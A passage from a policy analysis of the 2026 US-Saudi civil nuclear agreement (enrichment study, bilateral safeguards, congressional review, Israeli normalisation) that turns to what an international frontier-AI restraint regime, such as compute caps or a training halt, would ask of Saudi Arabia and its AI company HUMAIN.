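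Trump has reasons not to withhold his letter. The reactor sales would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and he needs Saudi cooperation in the war with Iran. Leber wonders whether he will give in to lobbying by the kingdom and the nuclear industry. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicted that the agreement would come into force that month. Riyadh can also wait for a later president, who could send the letter. Trump's term ends in January 2029, well before the kingdom could have a power reactor to fuel.

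### Israeli views and the lost inducement

Israeli politicians have disagreed about Saudi enrichment. In 2024 Netanyahu was reportedly prepared to accept an American nuclear agreement with Riyadh even if it allowed enrichment, presumably, according to Brookings, because he thought it essential for normalisation. Yair Lapid, then an opposition leader, said he would oppose any deal that allowed enrichment. Other Israeli officials have worried that the kingdom could eventually use an enrichment programme to make weapons.

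Netanyahu was reportedly willing to accept some added danger to Israel in exchange for relations with the most influential Arab state. Under the 2026 text, Israel gets the danger and nothing in return, so a politician who supported the earlier bargain could consistently oppose this one. Netanyahu's July statement praised the prospect of normalisation, and the parts that Axios quotes do not mention enrichment.

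Recognizing Israel might reduce one reason for Saudi Arabia to want a bomb, but an enrichment plant could still produce the same material. Trump's condition therefore addresses the complaint that Washington got too little for the agreement, but not the complaint that the agreement helps spread the means of making weapons.

Many critics, including AIPAC, the American pro-Israel lobby, object that the agreement fails to promote normalisation with Israel, although Washington had long held out nuclear cooperation as an incentive for it. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump sends classified Saudi nuke pact to Congress*, reports similar concern in Israel. The critics reason that once Saudi Arabia has its reactors and a path to enrichment, nobody can use them as an incentive.

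But Washington had been offering this inducement since 2023 without success. After October 2023, Riyadh's main public condition for recognition was a Palestinian state, which the United States could not deliver and Israel refused. Leber thinks Trump's businesslike approach reflected how little incentive the Saudis had left to recognise Israel. If no American offer could have persuaded Riyadh to drop that condition, Washington lost little by agreeing to nuclear cooperation separately. Squassoni expected the administration to argue that nuclear trade would make the kingdom feel more secure, and so improve the chances of an eventual rapprochement with Israel. She does not endorse that argument, and it is speculative.

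The critics are still partly right. An inducement that fails one year may work later, for example under an Israeli government willing to discuss a Palestinian state, and Washington could have saved it until then. How much it has given up depends on whether future presidents still make Riyadh earn the remaining approvals, above all the one for enrichment. Washington can also still offer the defence treaty.

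The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) argues that there is no strategic reason for the agreement, whether or not Saudi Arabia recognizes Israel by joining the accords. Pillar had similar doubts about the earlier package. He wrote that Israel and Saudi Arabia already cooperated extensively on security, so formal relations would not amount to a peace agreement.

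### Was enrichment a bargaining chip?

If Saudi Arabia's demand for enrichment was a bargaining chip, the government should have been willing to drop it in return for a defence treaty, which would have protected the kingdom far sooner than any centrifuge plant.

Biden offered Saudi Arabia a treaty in return for recognizing Israel. No published account describes an offer of a treaty in return for renouncing enrichment. Biden's offer still gave Riyadh a reason to drop its enrichment demand if that was only a weak bargaining chip, because a dispute over technology that Washington did not want to transfer could have delayed the whole package. Yet Brookings reported in 2024 that Saudi officials still wanted an American-built enrichment plant as well as the treaty.

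By December 2026 they had obtained part of both:

| | Terms under discussion in 2023–2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A treaty, in return for recognising Israel | A Strategic Defense Agreement, without recognition |
| Arms | Fewer restrictions on sales | F-35 sale agreed in principle, without recognition |
| Nuclear cooperation | An agreement, in return for recognition; enrichment disputed | Signed agreement with a possible path to enrichment, not yet in force; Trump demands recognition |
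| Palestinian state | A path to statehood | No Israeli commitment |
| Saudi recognition of Israel | To follow if Riyadh's conditions were met | Not given |

Waiting has therefore worked for Saudi Arabia, at least so far. Pillar explained in 2024 why it might, writing that the crown prince was in no hurry, thought Biden was anxious for a deal, and knew that he could offer normalisation only once. In 2026 he still had that offer to make. However, the defence agreement is worth less than the treaty he had wanted, since a later president could disregard it more easily than a commitment the Senate had approved. Some of the Saudi gains also came from events Riyadh did not plan, such as Trump's return to office and the war with Iran.

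This record counts against the idea that enrichment was only a bargaining chip. Riyadh kept asking for it when a treaty was on offer, and again after signing the defence agreement. But Saudi Arabia never got the full treaty, and may have been holding out for it. The treaty on offer also required recognition of Israel, which became much politically riskier for the crown prince after October 2023. He may have passed it up because of Palestine and public anger at home, in which case his choice shows very little about how much he valued enrichment. A fair test would be a Senate-approved American treaty that required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and nothing else, but there are no reports that Washington has ever proposed one.

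Saudi negotiators gave ground on how soon the kingdom might enrich uranium and with whose help, but they did not give up the option itself. In 2023 they reportedly wanted an enrichment plant, and in 2026 they settled for a two-year joint study and a path that needs American approval. Leber suggests one reason they might have wanted to keep the option. He thinks the talks took so long partly because Saudi officials insisted on a "better" deal than the UAE had obtained in 2009. The UAE had renounced enrichment, so keeping that option was the clearest way for Riyadh to show that its own terms were better.

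## What the 2026 agreement gives and withholds

In the July 2026 agreement, Saudi Arabia does not promise to forgo enrichment and does not accept the Additional Protocol. It also gets no centrifuges and no firm promise of any. Before an enrichment plant could operate with American help, the two governments would have to complete a joint study and reach a further written agreement, and the United States would have to decide separately whether to transfer the technology. Some of the terms are secret.

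### From declaration to signature

During the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025, the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, and Prince Abdulaziz signed a declaration that negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation were complete. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House announced that American companies would be the kingdom's "civil nuclear cooperation partners of choice". Gardner reported in *US lawmakers say any civil nuclear deal with Saudi must not create* that members of Congress were already warning of an arms race. On 19 November Wright told Fox News that there was "no enrichment" in the deal. Arms Control Today said it was unclear whether he meant the declaration or the 123 agreement that was to follow.

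Later that month the administration sent Congress the report that the law requires when a partner has no Additional Protocol in force, which suggested instead that the pact might allow enrichment. Gardner and Landay (2026) wrote in *US removing guardrails from proposed Saudi nuclear deal, document says* that the planned pact left out safeguards on which Washington had long insisted. In their place, the report described a bilateral safeguards agreement with extra checks on the most sensitive areas of possible cooperation, including enrichment and reprocessing. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, quoted by Gambrell, concluded that Saudi Arabia would probably get "a path to some type of uranium enrichment". Her conclusion was reasonable, because negotiators were unlikely to design inspections for an activity they meant to exclude, and the final text proved her right.

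On 24 February 2026, FDD (2026) expected the agreement to reach Congress within days or weeks. The war with Iran began four days later, which may explain some of the delay. In May, the administration said Trump was reviewing a draft (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on 22 July (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

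Trump then posted that the deal did not allow uranium enrichment, according to NucNet. This is true only in the sense that signing the deal does not by itself authorise enrichment. AIPAC's *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026) points out that the text does not match Trump's description.

### The path to enrichment

The agreement covers uranium that the United States supplies and uranium that Saudi Arabia produces with American equipment. According to the text, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, this uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", but only after they complete a Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. The study begins when the agreement takes effect and lasts two years.

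The officials running the study may explore ways to support the "long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries. They will also look for technologies that American companies could develop or demonstrate in the United States and later install in Saudi Arabia. They must consider whether the IAEA could inspect such a plant effectively and how much it would increase the risk of proliferation.

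A study that looked only at profit should conclude that a Saudi enrichment plant isn't worth building, because two reactors are too small a market and the known Saudi ore is poor. But the wording encourages officials to look for ways to make enrichment profitable, and exports could improve the plant's finances. The Arms Control Association wants Congress to ask who will conduct the study and whether they have conflicts of interest.

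Even a favourable study would not oblige Washington to approve a plant. The two governments would then discuss the transfer of "sensitive nuclear facilities or sensitive nuclear technologies" and the domestic procedures for authorising it. The United States could therefore consent to enrichment and still refuse to supply centrifuges.

A plant that used American technology could enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, which is enough for ordinary power reactors. Before it could enrich up to 20 percent, the governments would have to complete another study of enrichment at that level. Some research reactors and several designs for small power reactors need fuel enriched above 5 percent. The higher limit would be a substantial concession, because uranium at 20 percent takes much less additional work to bring to weapons grade than uranium at 5 percent. Neither limit appears to apply to a plant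 that Saudi Arabia built without American technology.

If the agreement takes effect at the end of 2026, the study should finish at the end of 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office. Any delay would leave the decision to his successor. Urenco started the first cascades at its New Mexico plant about six and a half years after the licence application. At that pace, a Saudi plant would open in about 2035.

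It is also unclear whose technology the plant would use. The United States has too little civil enrichment capacity to meet its own needs. The New Mexico plant belongs to a European company, so Washington couldn't simply offer its design to Riyadh. The study includes technologies that still need development, which suggests that the United States may have nothing ready to supply.

According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. Its agreement with South Korea allows uranium enrichment to less than 20 percent if a high-level joint commission agrees. The United States opposed any use of this provision until Trump changed the policy in November 2025, and the talks with South Korea still exclude American technology. Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors, could therefore receive help that the United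 States is withholding from South Korea, an ally with a large nuclear industry.

### The reported ten-year clause and the side letters

The published text doesn't specify who would build or run an enrichment plant. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and operate so that Saudis never had direct access to the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study came out against such a plant, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich uranium by itself or with another foreign partner.

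If the newspaper is right, a negative study would only postpone Saudi enrichment. Saudi Arabia could wait ten years and then build a plant outside the bilateral safeguards agreement. The Additional Protocol would not apply either, unless a foreign supplier insisted on it. The prospect of such a plant would give American officials a reason to approve one that they controlled.

The clause would also restrict Saudi Arabia more than an ordinary consent right does. Without it, the agreement would not stop the kingdom from enriching its own ore in a plant of its own design at any time. A binding ten-year wait would be a shorter version of the moratorium Einhorn proposed in 2018. Riyadh would then have accepted a temporary ban after refusing a permanent one for more than a decade. But this conclusion depends on a newspaper's account of an unpublished term, and it isn't clear when the ten years would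 begin.

The details may be in two classified side letters that the administration sent to Congress, one of which reportedly deals with the preference for American suppliers. In September several leading Democratic senators and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration to declassify both, and it declined. Senator Jeff Merkley, who has read them, said there was "no reason they should be secret", according to the Associated Press report carried by ETV Bharat.

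The secrecy makes the agreement harder to assess, both for critics who suspect hidden concessions to Riyadh and for supporters who might otherwise cite a Saudi moratorium on enrichment. It may also suit the Saudi government, which has called enrichment its right for years and would not have to defend a moratorium in public. This is speculation, and the letters may not contain a moratorium.

A black box would make it harder for Saudis to learn how to enrich uranium, but the Arms Control Association expects that information could still leak during the joint study, through the Saudi nuclear regulator, or when the kingdom prepares its declarations to the IAEA. The plant would also need protection in a war. Attacks on Saudi infrastructure by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement aligned with Iran, have raised the same worry about reactors, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon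 on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

### Inspections at covered sites

The bilateral safeguards agreement requires all joint enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing to take place at a covered site. Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the IAEA a list of these sites and a description of each building, and must update both every year. It must also report nuclear imports from the United States and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. No joint nuclear activity may begin until the safeguards agreement is in place.

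At covered sites, inspectors would have much the same powers as under the Additional Protocol, but the powers would not extend to the rest of the country:

| | Additional Protocol | Bilateral safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Places across the country that support the nuclear programme, including those without nuclear material | Covered sites only |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site | The same |
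| Undeclared locations | Inspectors can request access to resolve an inconsistency or check for hidden activity | Apparently no right of access; the two governments consult the IAEA |
| Uranium mining and milling | The state reports its mines and mills, and inspectors can visit them | Apparently not covered if Saudi Arabia works alone |
| Research without nuclear material | The state reports fuel-cycle research across the country | Covered sites only |
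| Environmental samples | At particular locations, and over a wide area with the IAEA board's approval | At particular locations on covered sites |

The agreement provides for snap inspections at covered sites, where they would be useful, although critics sometimes complain that it lacks them. A plant sized for the two planned reactors could do about 1,000 SWU of work a day. Starting with its own 5 percent enriched uranium, it would need about 1,560 SWU to produce 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contain roughly enough uranium-235 for a bomb. On paper that is a day and a half of work, but the operators would first have to rearrange the cascades, which could take weeks. How often inspectors come therefore matters as much as how little notice they give. The IAEA decides how often to use its short-notice access, but it must keep the visits "to the minimum consistent with the objective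 of the agreement".

The agreement is much weaker for suspicious buildings outside the sites it covers. Suppose satellite images suggest there is a centrifuge workshop in a Saudi industrial district. The Additional Protocol would let inspectors ask to visit it at a day's notice, but the bilateral agreement appears to give them no such right. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unresolved, Washington and Riyadh must immediately consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but Saudi Arabia has not agreed in advance to open other locations. The IAEA could still request a special inspection under the kingdom's ordinary safeguards agreement, but it rarely uses that power, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

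The gap in mining makes a hidden plant harder to detect. If Saudi Arabia mined and milled uranium on its own, the IAEA might not know how much ore concentrate the country had, and so might not notice if some went to an undeclared plant. The administration's proliferation assessment describes the agreement as "added confidence" against the diversion of material, which is a different problem from undeclared activity. It also notes that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on exports and on goods with both civil and military uses.

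Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has defended the arrangement. He told Al-Monitor (2026) in September that the Additional Protocol would be the "ideal setup" but that Riyadh was preparing to go beyond its core obligations. On 18 November, during a meeting of the agency's board, he called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for "the specific agreement we have". The board approved the text later in the meeting, according to diplomats cited in The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*.

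Grossi's judgement about covered sites should be taken seriously, because he knows better than most people what his inspectors can do. But he was comparing the terms with what the two governments were willing to sign, and he still hoped that Saudi Arabia would adopt the Protocol. He is also running for UN secretary-general, and needs the United States at least not to block him.

### What each side gave up

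| Matter | What Washington had sought | What Riyadh had sought | Terms of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A permanent ban | No ban and, reportedly by 2023, an American-built plant | No permanent ban; a study, then American consent in writing |
| Enrichment technology | No transfer | Access to it | Transfer possible after separate American authorisation |
| Inspections | Additional Protocol | No requirements beyond the NPT | Extra inspections at covered sites |
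| Suppliers | A large role for American companies | Bids from several countries | "Qualified suppliers", mainly American |

Washington gave up more of its stated policy than Riyadh did. It dropped the two conditions that had stalled earlier talks, and agreed to discuss transferring technology it had refused to every other country without nuclear weapons. Riyadh accepted inspections that go beyond its treaty obligations, although in 2022 it had told exporting countries not to ask for them.

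The supplier clause may be the bigger Saudi concession. The kingdom "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and every other part of the fuel cycle. A company can qualify if it holds or has applied for an American nuclear licence, or has funding or authorisation from the Department of Energy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says this largely shuts out foreign competitors. The Straits Times reports that the deal calls for AP1000 reactors, which would benefit the American company Westinghouse. If the clause covers enrichment, as its wording suggests, it would also make it harder for Riyadh to get centrifuges from Russia or China.

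The exclusion isn't complete, because the two governments can add any other company to the list by written agreement. The Arms Control Association doesn't know what will happen to the Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean bids Riyadh has already received. It also notes that India has not bought an American reactor since its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States. Saudi Arabia could likewise accept the preference for American companies in principle and then order reactors slowly or not at all.

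Saudi Arabia can claim victory, because it refused both American conditions, waited, and got an agreement without either. The UAE, which accepted both, may now ask Washington to reconsider its terms. AGSI adds that the kingdom has an opportunity to develop its own nuclear industry while keeping the United States engaged for 30 years.

Yet Riyadh has gained little so far. The NPT already allowed it to enrich uranium under safeguards, but it lacked the technology, which the agreement does not provide. After the study, Washington can still withhold its consent, or consent to enrichment but refuse to supply the centrifuges, and the president who decides may be much less friendly than Trump. Meanwhile, the kingdom has promised to favour American suppliers and accept additional inspections. On this view, it made real commercial concessions in return for an option that Washington controls.

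Which reading is right depends largely on whether the ten-year clause exists. If Saudi Arabia may enrich without American approval after ten years, the United States has obtained a delay but no lasting control, and Saudi Arabia has kept what mattered to it. If there is no such clause, Saudi Arabia still hasn't renounced enrichment, but it may have no practical way to get a plant for many years without American cooperation. In both cases, Saudi Arabia preserved the principle it had defended since 2012 and accepted conditions on how and when it could act on it.

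### The argument over the deal

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Wright promised benefits for American workers and "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". An administration official claimed only that the agreement contains every nonproliferation term the Atomic Energy Act requires. That is correct, because the Act requires neither a ban on enrichment nor the Additional Protocol. Wright's claim about the highest standards is hard to defend while the agreement with the UAE, which includes both, remains in force.

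Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, calls comparisons between the Saudi programme and Iran's "a false equivalency". He argues that Iran wants a nuclear weapon, that the agreement would not let the Saudis build one, and that with IAEA monitoring "we would know if there were anything different going on". The comparison is loose, since Iran built secret enrichment sites and there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has. But Cornyn's confidence in the monitoring is justified only for declared material and covered sites, and a government that decided to build a bomb would have good reason to work at sites the monitoring does not cover.

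In November 2025, Jim Risch, the Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, both said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. Risch has since been telling wavering colleagues that the safeguards are sufficient. Marco Rubio's position shifted in a similar way when he moved from the Senate to the State Department, and he now argues that the deal keeps China and Russia out of the Saudi programme. Both men may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the reversals suggest that congressional support for the gold standard was weaker than it looked when no president was asking Republicans to abandon it.

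Davenport's main objection is that Washington is opening a path to enrichment in a country whose leaders have threatened to build a bomb, and is doing so without the inspections best suited to finding a secret programme. She also doubts that Americans could keep the technology from leaking or protect a plant in a conflict. FDD, which usually takes a harder line on Iran than the arms control groups do, had similarly warned in February that the agreement might make it easier for Riyadh to get a weapon.

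Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, calls the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". In Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal*, he predicts that Iran, the UAE, Egypt and Turkey will "accept nothing less" than Saudi Arabia gets. The worry about precedent is reasonable, especially since the administration is reportedly preparing up to 20 more nuclear agreements. But even if those countries want the same terms, each would still need a supplier to build a plant.

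Some of Markey's other claims are overstated. He said that every American nuclear agreement since 1997 had included the Additional Protocol, but those with Argentina and Brazil did not. He also accused Trump of "sharing nuclear bomb technology", according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026). The agreement itself transfers no enrichment technology, and any decision to transfer it is at least two years away.

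Some Republicans also criticise the deal. Kennedy of Louisiana called the expectation that the Saudis would use the programme peacefully "an adorable thought". He asked why the United States would fight to keep one Middle Eastern country from getting a nuclear weapon while encouraging another. John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment.

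Einhorn takes a position between the two camps. In Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks*, he favours letting the agreement go ahead with measures to make it safer. The 2026 terms partly resemble the compromise he suggested in 2018, since the joint study serves some of the purposes of the commission he proposed. But the published text includes neither the binding 15-year ban nor the Additional Protocol that he suggested.

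Congress could approve the agreement with conditions, for example by making export licences depend on Saudi acceptance of the Additional Protocol. Markey and Merkley want the administration to commit in writing not to transfer enrichment technology after the study without another congressional review and vote. The administration has not agreed. Such a vote would come when the danger is greatest and officials know which technology they would be transferring, who would run the plant and how inspectors would monitor it.

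This seems better than blocking the agreement, provided Congress can make the conditions binding. Without the agreement, the IAEA would lose the additional inspections and Riyadh would still have made no promise about enrichment. But a president's written commitment might not bind his successor, and Trump could veto a law. Saudi Arabia could also object that Washington was changing the terms after signing. If Congress can't secure the conditions, opponents have a stronger case for rejecting the agreement now, while Riyadh still wants something from Washington.

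### The review in Congress

Trump submitted the agreement on 24 August, but the 90-day review period did not start until the Senate returned from its summer recess on 14 September (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). That day Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, introduced a resolution of disapproval in the House. Merkley and Markey introduced theirs in the Senate on 15 October (Krakoff, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The committee then had 45 days to consider it, so the full Senate could not vote until the end of November.

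By then, little time was left. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency and Jewish Insider put the end of the review at 13 December, one day earlier than the Associated Press. The House has no fast-track procedure for such a resolution, and Merkley said the House could not vote before the deadline. He accused the administration of timing the submission so that recesses would prevent Congress from acting. The dates are consistent with his complaint but don't prove intent. The review period ran without a break through the campaign for the November elections, and if it had started three weeks later, it would have continued into the next Congress.

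The sponsors expected a Senate vote between 3 and 8 December. As of 4 December, there was no report that the Senate had voted or that the two governments had exchanged the diplomatic letters needed to bring the agreement into force. If only the Senate voted to disapprove, the vote would have no legal effect, but it would embarrass Trump and show the Saudis how little support the agreement had. The agreement will not take effect automatically when the review ends, because Trump may withhold his letter until Saudi Arabia recognises Israel.

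Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control in January. Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or tighten its terms. The new Congress can't reopen the 90-day review, and its majorities will fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. But it can hold hearings, refuse money, and attach conditions to bills that the president needs to sign. AGSI expects that the new Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

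Wright has already been calling Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who will chair the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. If the agreement takes effect in December or January, the joint study will last almost exactly as long as the new Congress. Coons and his colleagues could spend those two years questioning the officials conducting it, but the next president and the Congress after theirs would probably make the decision on enrichment.

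## What an AI restraint regime would ask of Saudi Arabia

In the nuclear talks, American negotiators could ask Saudi Arabia to give up something specific, namely plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The equivalent for frontier AI is less clear. No restraint regime was in force in October 2026, so the possible demands come from researchers' proposals, which differ widely in what they would leave the kingdom free to do.

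### What the kingdom would give up

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. These calculations set the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference.

For Saudi Arabia, forgoing frontier AI would mean making a binding promise that nobody would train a general-purpose model above an agreed size in the kingdom, or abroad on its behalf. The promise could be a permanent renunciation or a moratorium. The kingdom could still use frontier models that others had trained, rent out computing power, and own shares in foreign developers.

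Renting out computing power is the hardest activity to separate from training, because the same chips can train models and run them. Saudi Arabia would keep its promise if a data centre there only ran models for an American client, but would break it if the client trained its next frontier model there, even though the developer was not Saudi. A promise covering only Saudi developers would avoid this problem but leave a large gap in any agreement meant to stop frontier training everywhere. The UAE's nuclear ban covers its whole territory for a similar reason.

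### What HUMAIN does now

Saudi Arabia conducts most of its relevant AI activity through HUMAIN, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). The crown prince launched HUMAIN in May 2025 and chairs it. *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), the fund's announcement, lists data centres, cloud services and advanced models among the company's products, and promises "one of the world's most powerful multimodal Arabic large language models". These are the aims of a regional supplier of computing and Arabic AI, and the announcement does not claim that HUMAIN will build the world's most capable model.

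HUMAIN already runs other developers' models inside the kingdom. In August 2025 it installed two from OpenAI, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN deploys OpenAI's latest open-source models on Groq platform inside Saudi Arabia*. Both are open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with enough hardware can run. By September 2026 HUMAIN's cloud service was handling work for Saudi government bodies and businesses on Nvidia chips, and the American software company Adobe was due to move some of its AI work there, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. A second installation, with AMD chips, was also running, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

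The plans for hosting are much larger. In October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, or about 27,000 chips. Of this, 50 megawatts would serve an unnamed American client from the middle of 2027, though The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that this portion still needs a final agreement. HUMAIN's target is about 3 gigawatts by 2030, so the October deal would supply less than 3 percent of it.

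One of the plans would bring frontier training into the kingdom. HUMAIN and Elon Musk's xAI intend to build a data centre of more than 500 megawatts, where xAI would train and run future versions of its Grok models, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access* reports that HUMAIN also invested $3 billion in xAI in 2026, shortly before Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI. HUMAIN's press release, carried by Zawya, describes the resulting stake as a significant minority holding that has since been converted into SpaceX shares.

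HUMAIN has done less in training. Its most advanced documented model, humain-m3, came out in September 2026. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* that HUMAIN commissioned the model from the Shanghai company MiniMax, which made it by further training its own open-weight model on Arabic material. HUMAIN reports that humain-m3 averaged 89.37 percent on seven Arabic tests, ahead of leading American models. If the figures hold up, the model is at the frontier in Arabic, but not necessarily overall.

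HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has also promised that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, will be available in the kingdom in December 2026, according to Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*. He didn't say who made it. The description roughly fits Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot presented in July as the largest of its kind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). If Amin meant Kimi K3, HUMAIN would be hosting another company's model.

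Saudi Arabia uses advanced models, hosts computing power and invests in a foreign frontier developer, but mostly adapts models that others have trained. It may want to do more. In August 2026, HUMAIN and the French developer Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros, which includes plans for "frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic". A promise to forgo frontier AI would stop few existing Saudi projects, but it could stop the Mistral collaboration and the training at the xAI site.

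### What HUMAIN means by sovereignty

HUMAIN and its partners often describe their goal as sovereign AI. Mistral defines this as AI that keeps data, computing and operations under the customer's control. When HUMAIN installed the OpenAI models, Amin said that Saudis could now "access frontier AI with full sovereignty", although an American company had trained the models. Sovereignty in this sense depends much more on who runs the system than on who made it.

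When Amin promised the 3-trillion-parameter model, he also called HUMAIN "completely independent, resilient and sovereign". This was an overstatement, because the company's advanced chips come from American suppliers and need American export approval. But controlling its own operations still has some value for HUMAIN, even with foreign components. Once HUMAIN has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't cut off access, as it could if HUMAIN were renting the model over the internet.

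The two governments' official language is also about building. On 19 November 2025 the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) covers the supply of advanced chips, data centres, investment and "building national capabilities". It does not mention limits on frontier development, nor do HUMAIN's launch announcement or Amin's remarks about the new model. Announcements meant to attract customers and investors would be unlikely to mention such limits, so their absence is weak evidence of how Riyadh would answer a serious proposal.

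### A halt for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has published the most detailed proposal for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI much smarter than humans until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. It argues that the halt must cover every country, because if only the two leaders stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

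The agreement would measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. HUMAIN already runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the agreement's limit for new models.

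Humain-m3 shows how the limits might work in practice. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. The base model has about 428 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time, according to MiniMax. The Arabic training used more than a trillion tokens, as Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, reports from HUMAIN's announcement. The further training therefore took at least

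6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion = about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

That would need approval on its own. If inspectors also counted the base model's training, the total would pass 10²⁴ if MiniMax used more than about 6 trillion tokens for the base, as developers of comparable models usually do. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count that training, and they might set a separate, lower limit for further training. The decision would matter to Saudi Arabia because it obtained its best Arabic model by adapting another developer's.

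The kingdom is also acquiring enough hardware to exceed the upper limit quickly. The first phase of the October deal with Nvidia is about 6,000 chips. If each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two and a half days. So inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing from week to week.

The proposal would give them that access. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. HUMAIN's newest chips are each more than twice as fast as an H100, so a server with eight of them would be over the limit. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, since the agreement would restrict research into better training methods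 as well as training itself.

For HUMAIN, inspection could be a bigger problem than the ban on training. Amin has promised customers computing "without any control claim that leaves the country", and foreign inspectors with a say over how the chips are used would have such a claim. A halt would leave Saudi companies with existing models, including those HUMAIN hosts, but would take away some of the control HUMAIN is selling.

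Scher and colleagues expect security benefits and access to AI infrastructure to encourage reluctant countries to join. If these incentives failed, members could impose economic sanctions, and might even disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. The agreement's executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Riyadh could argue that a country with several gigawatts of data centres qualifies. Without a seat, it would have no vote on when the halt ended.

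The end of the halt is one of the proposal's less settled parts. It has no fixed date and would depend on conditions such as a long record of success in making AI systems safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might end, suggests that governments may trust a condition more if it has worked in an earlier treaty. No earlier treaty provides a precedent for judging whether superintelligence is safe, so a country with no say in that judgement would have particular reason to worry about it.

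### A cap on training

A simpler agreement would limit only the computing power anyone may use to train a model, without restricting research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such an agreement. Inspectors would still have to find large groups of chips and check how they were being used, but they would not need to monitor research.

This would require less of Saudi Arabia, and less each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually as methods improve. After four years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing at the start. HUMAIN could obey the cap and keep improving its models for as long as published research or its partners supplied better methods.

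The same arithmetic is the main objection to a cap. If methods keep improving, negotiators must either lower the cap repeatedly or accept that dangerous models will eventually fit under it. Each reduction would mean renegotiating with countries that had accepted the original figure. It would also extend inspections to smaller groups of chips, which in Saudi Arabia might belong to oil companies and banks.

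### A two-tier bargain

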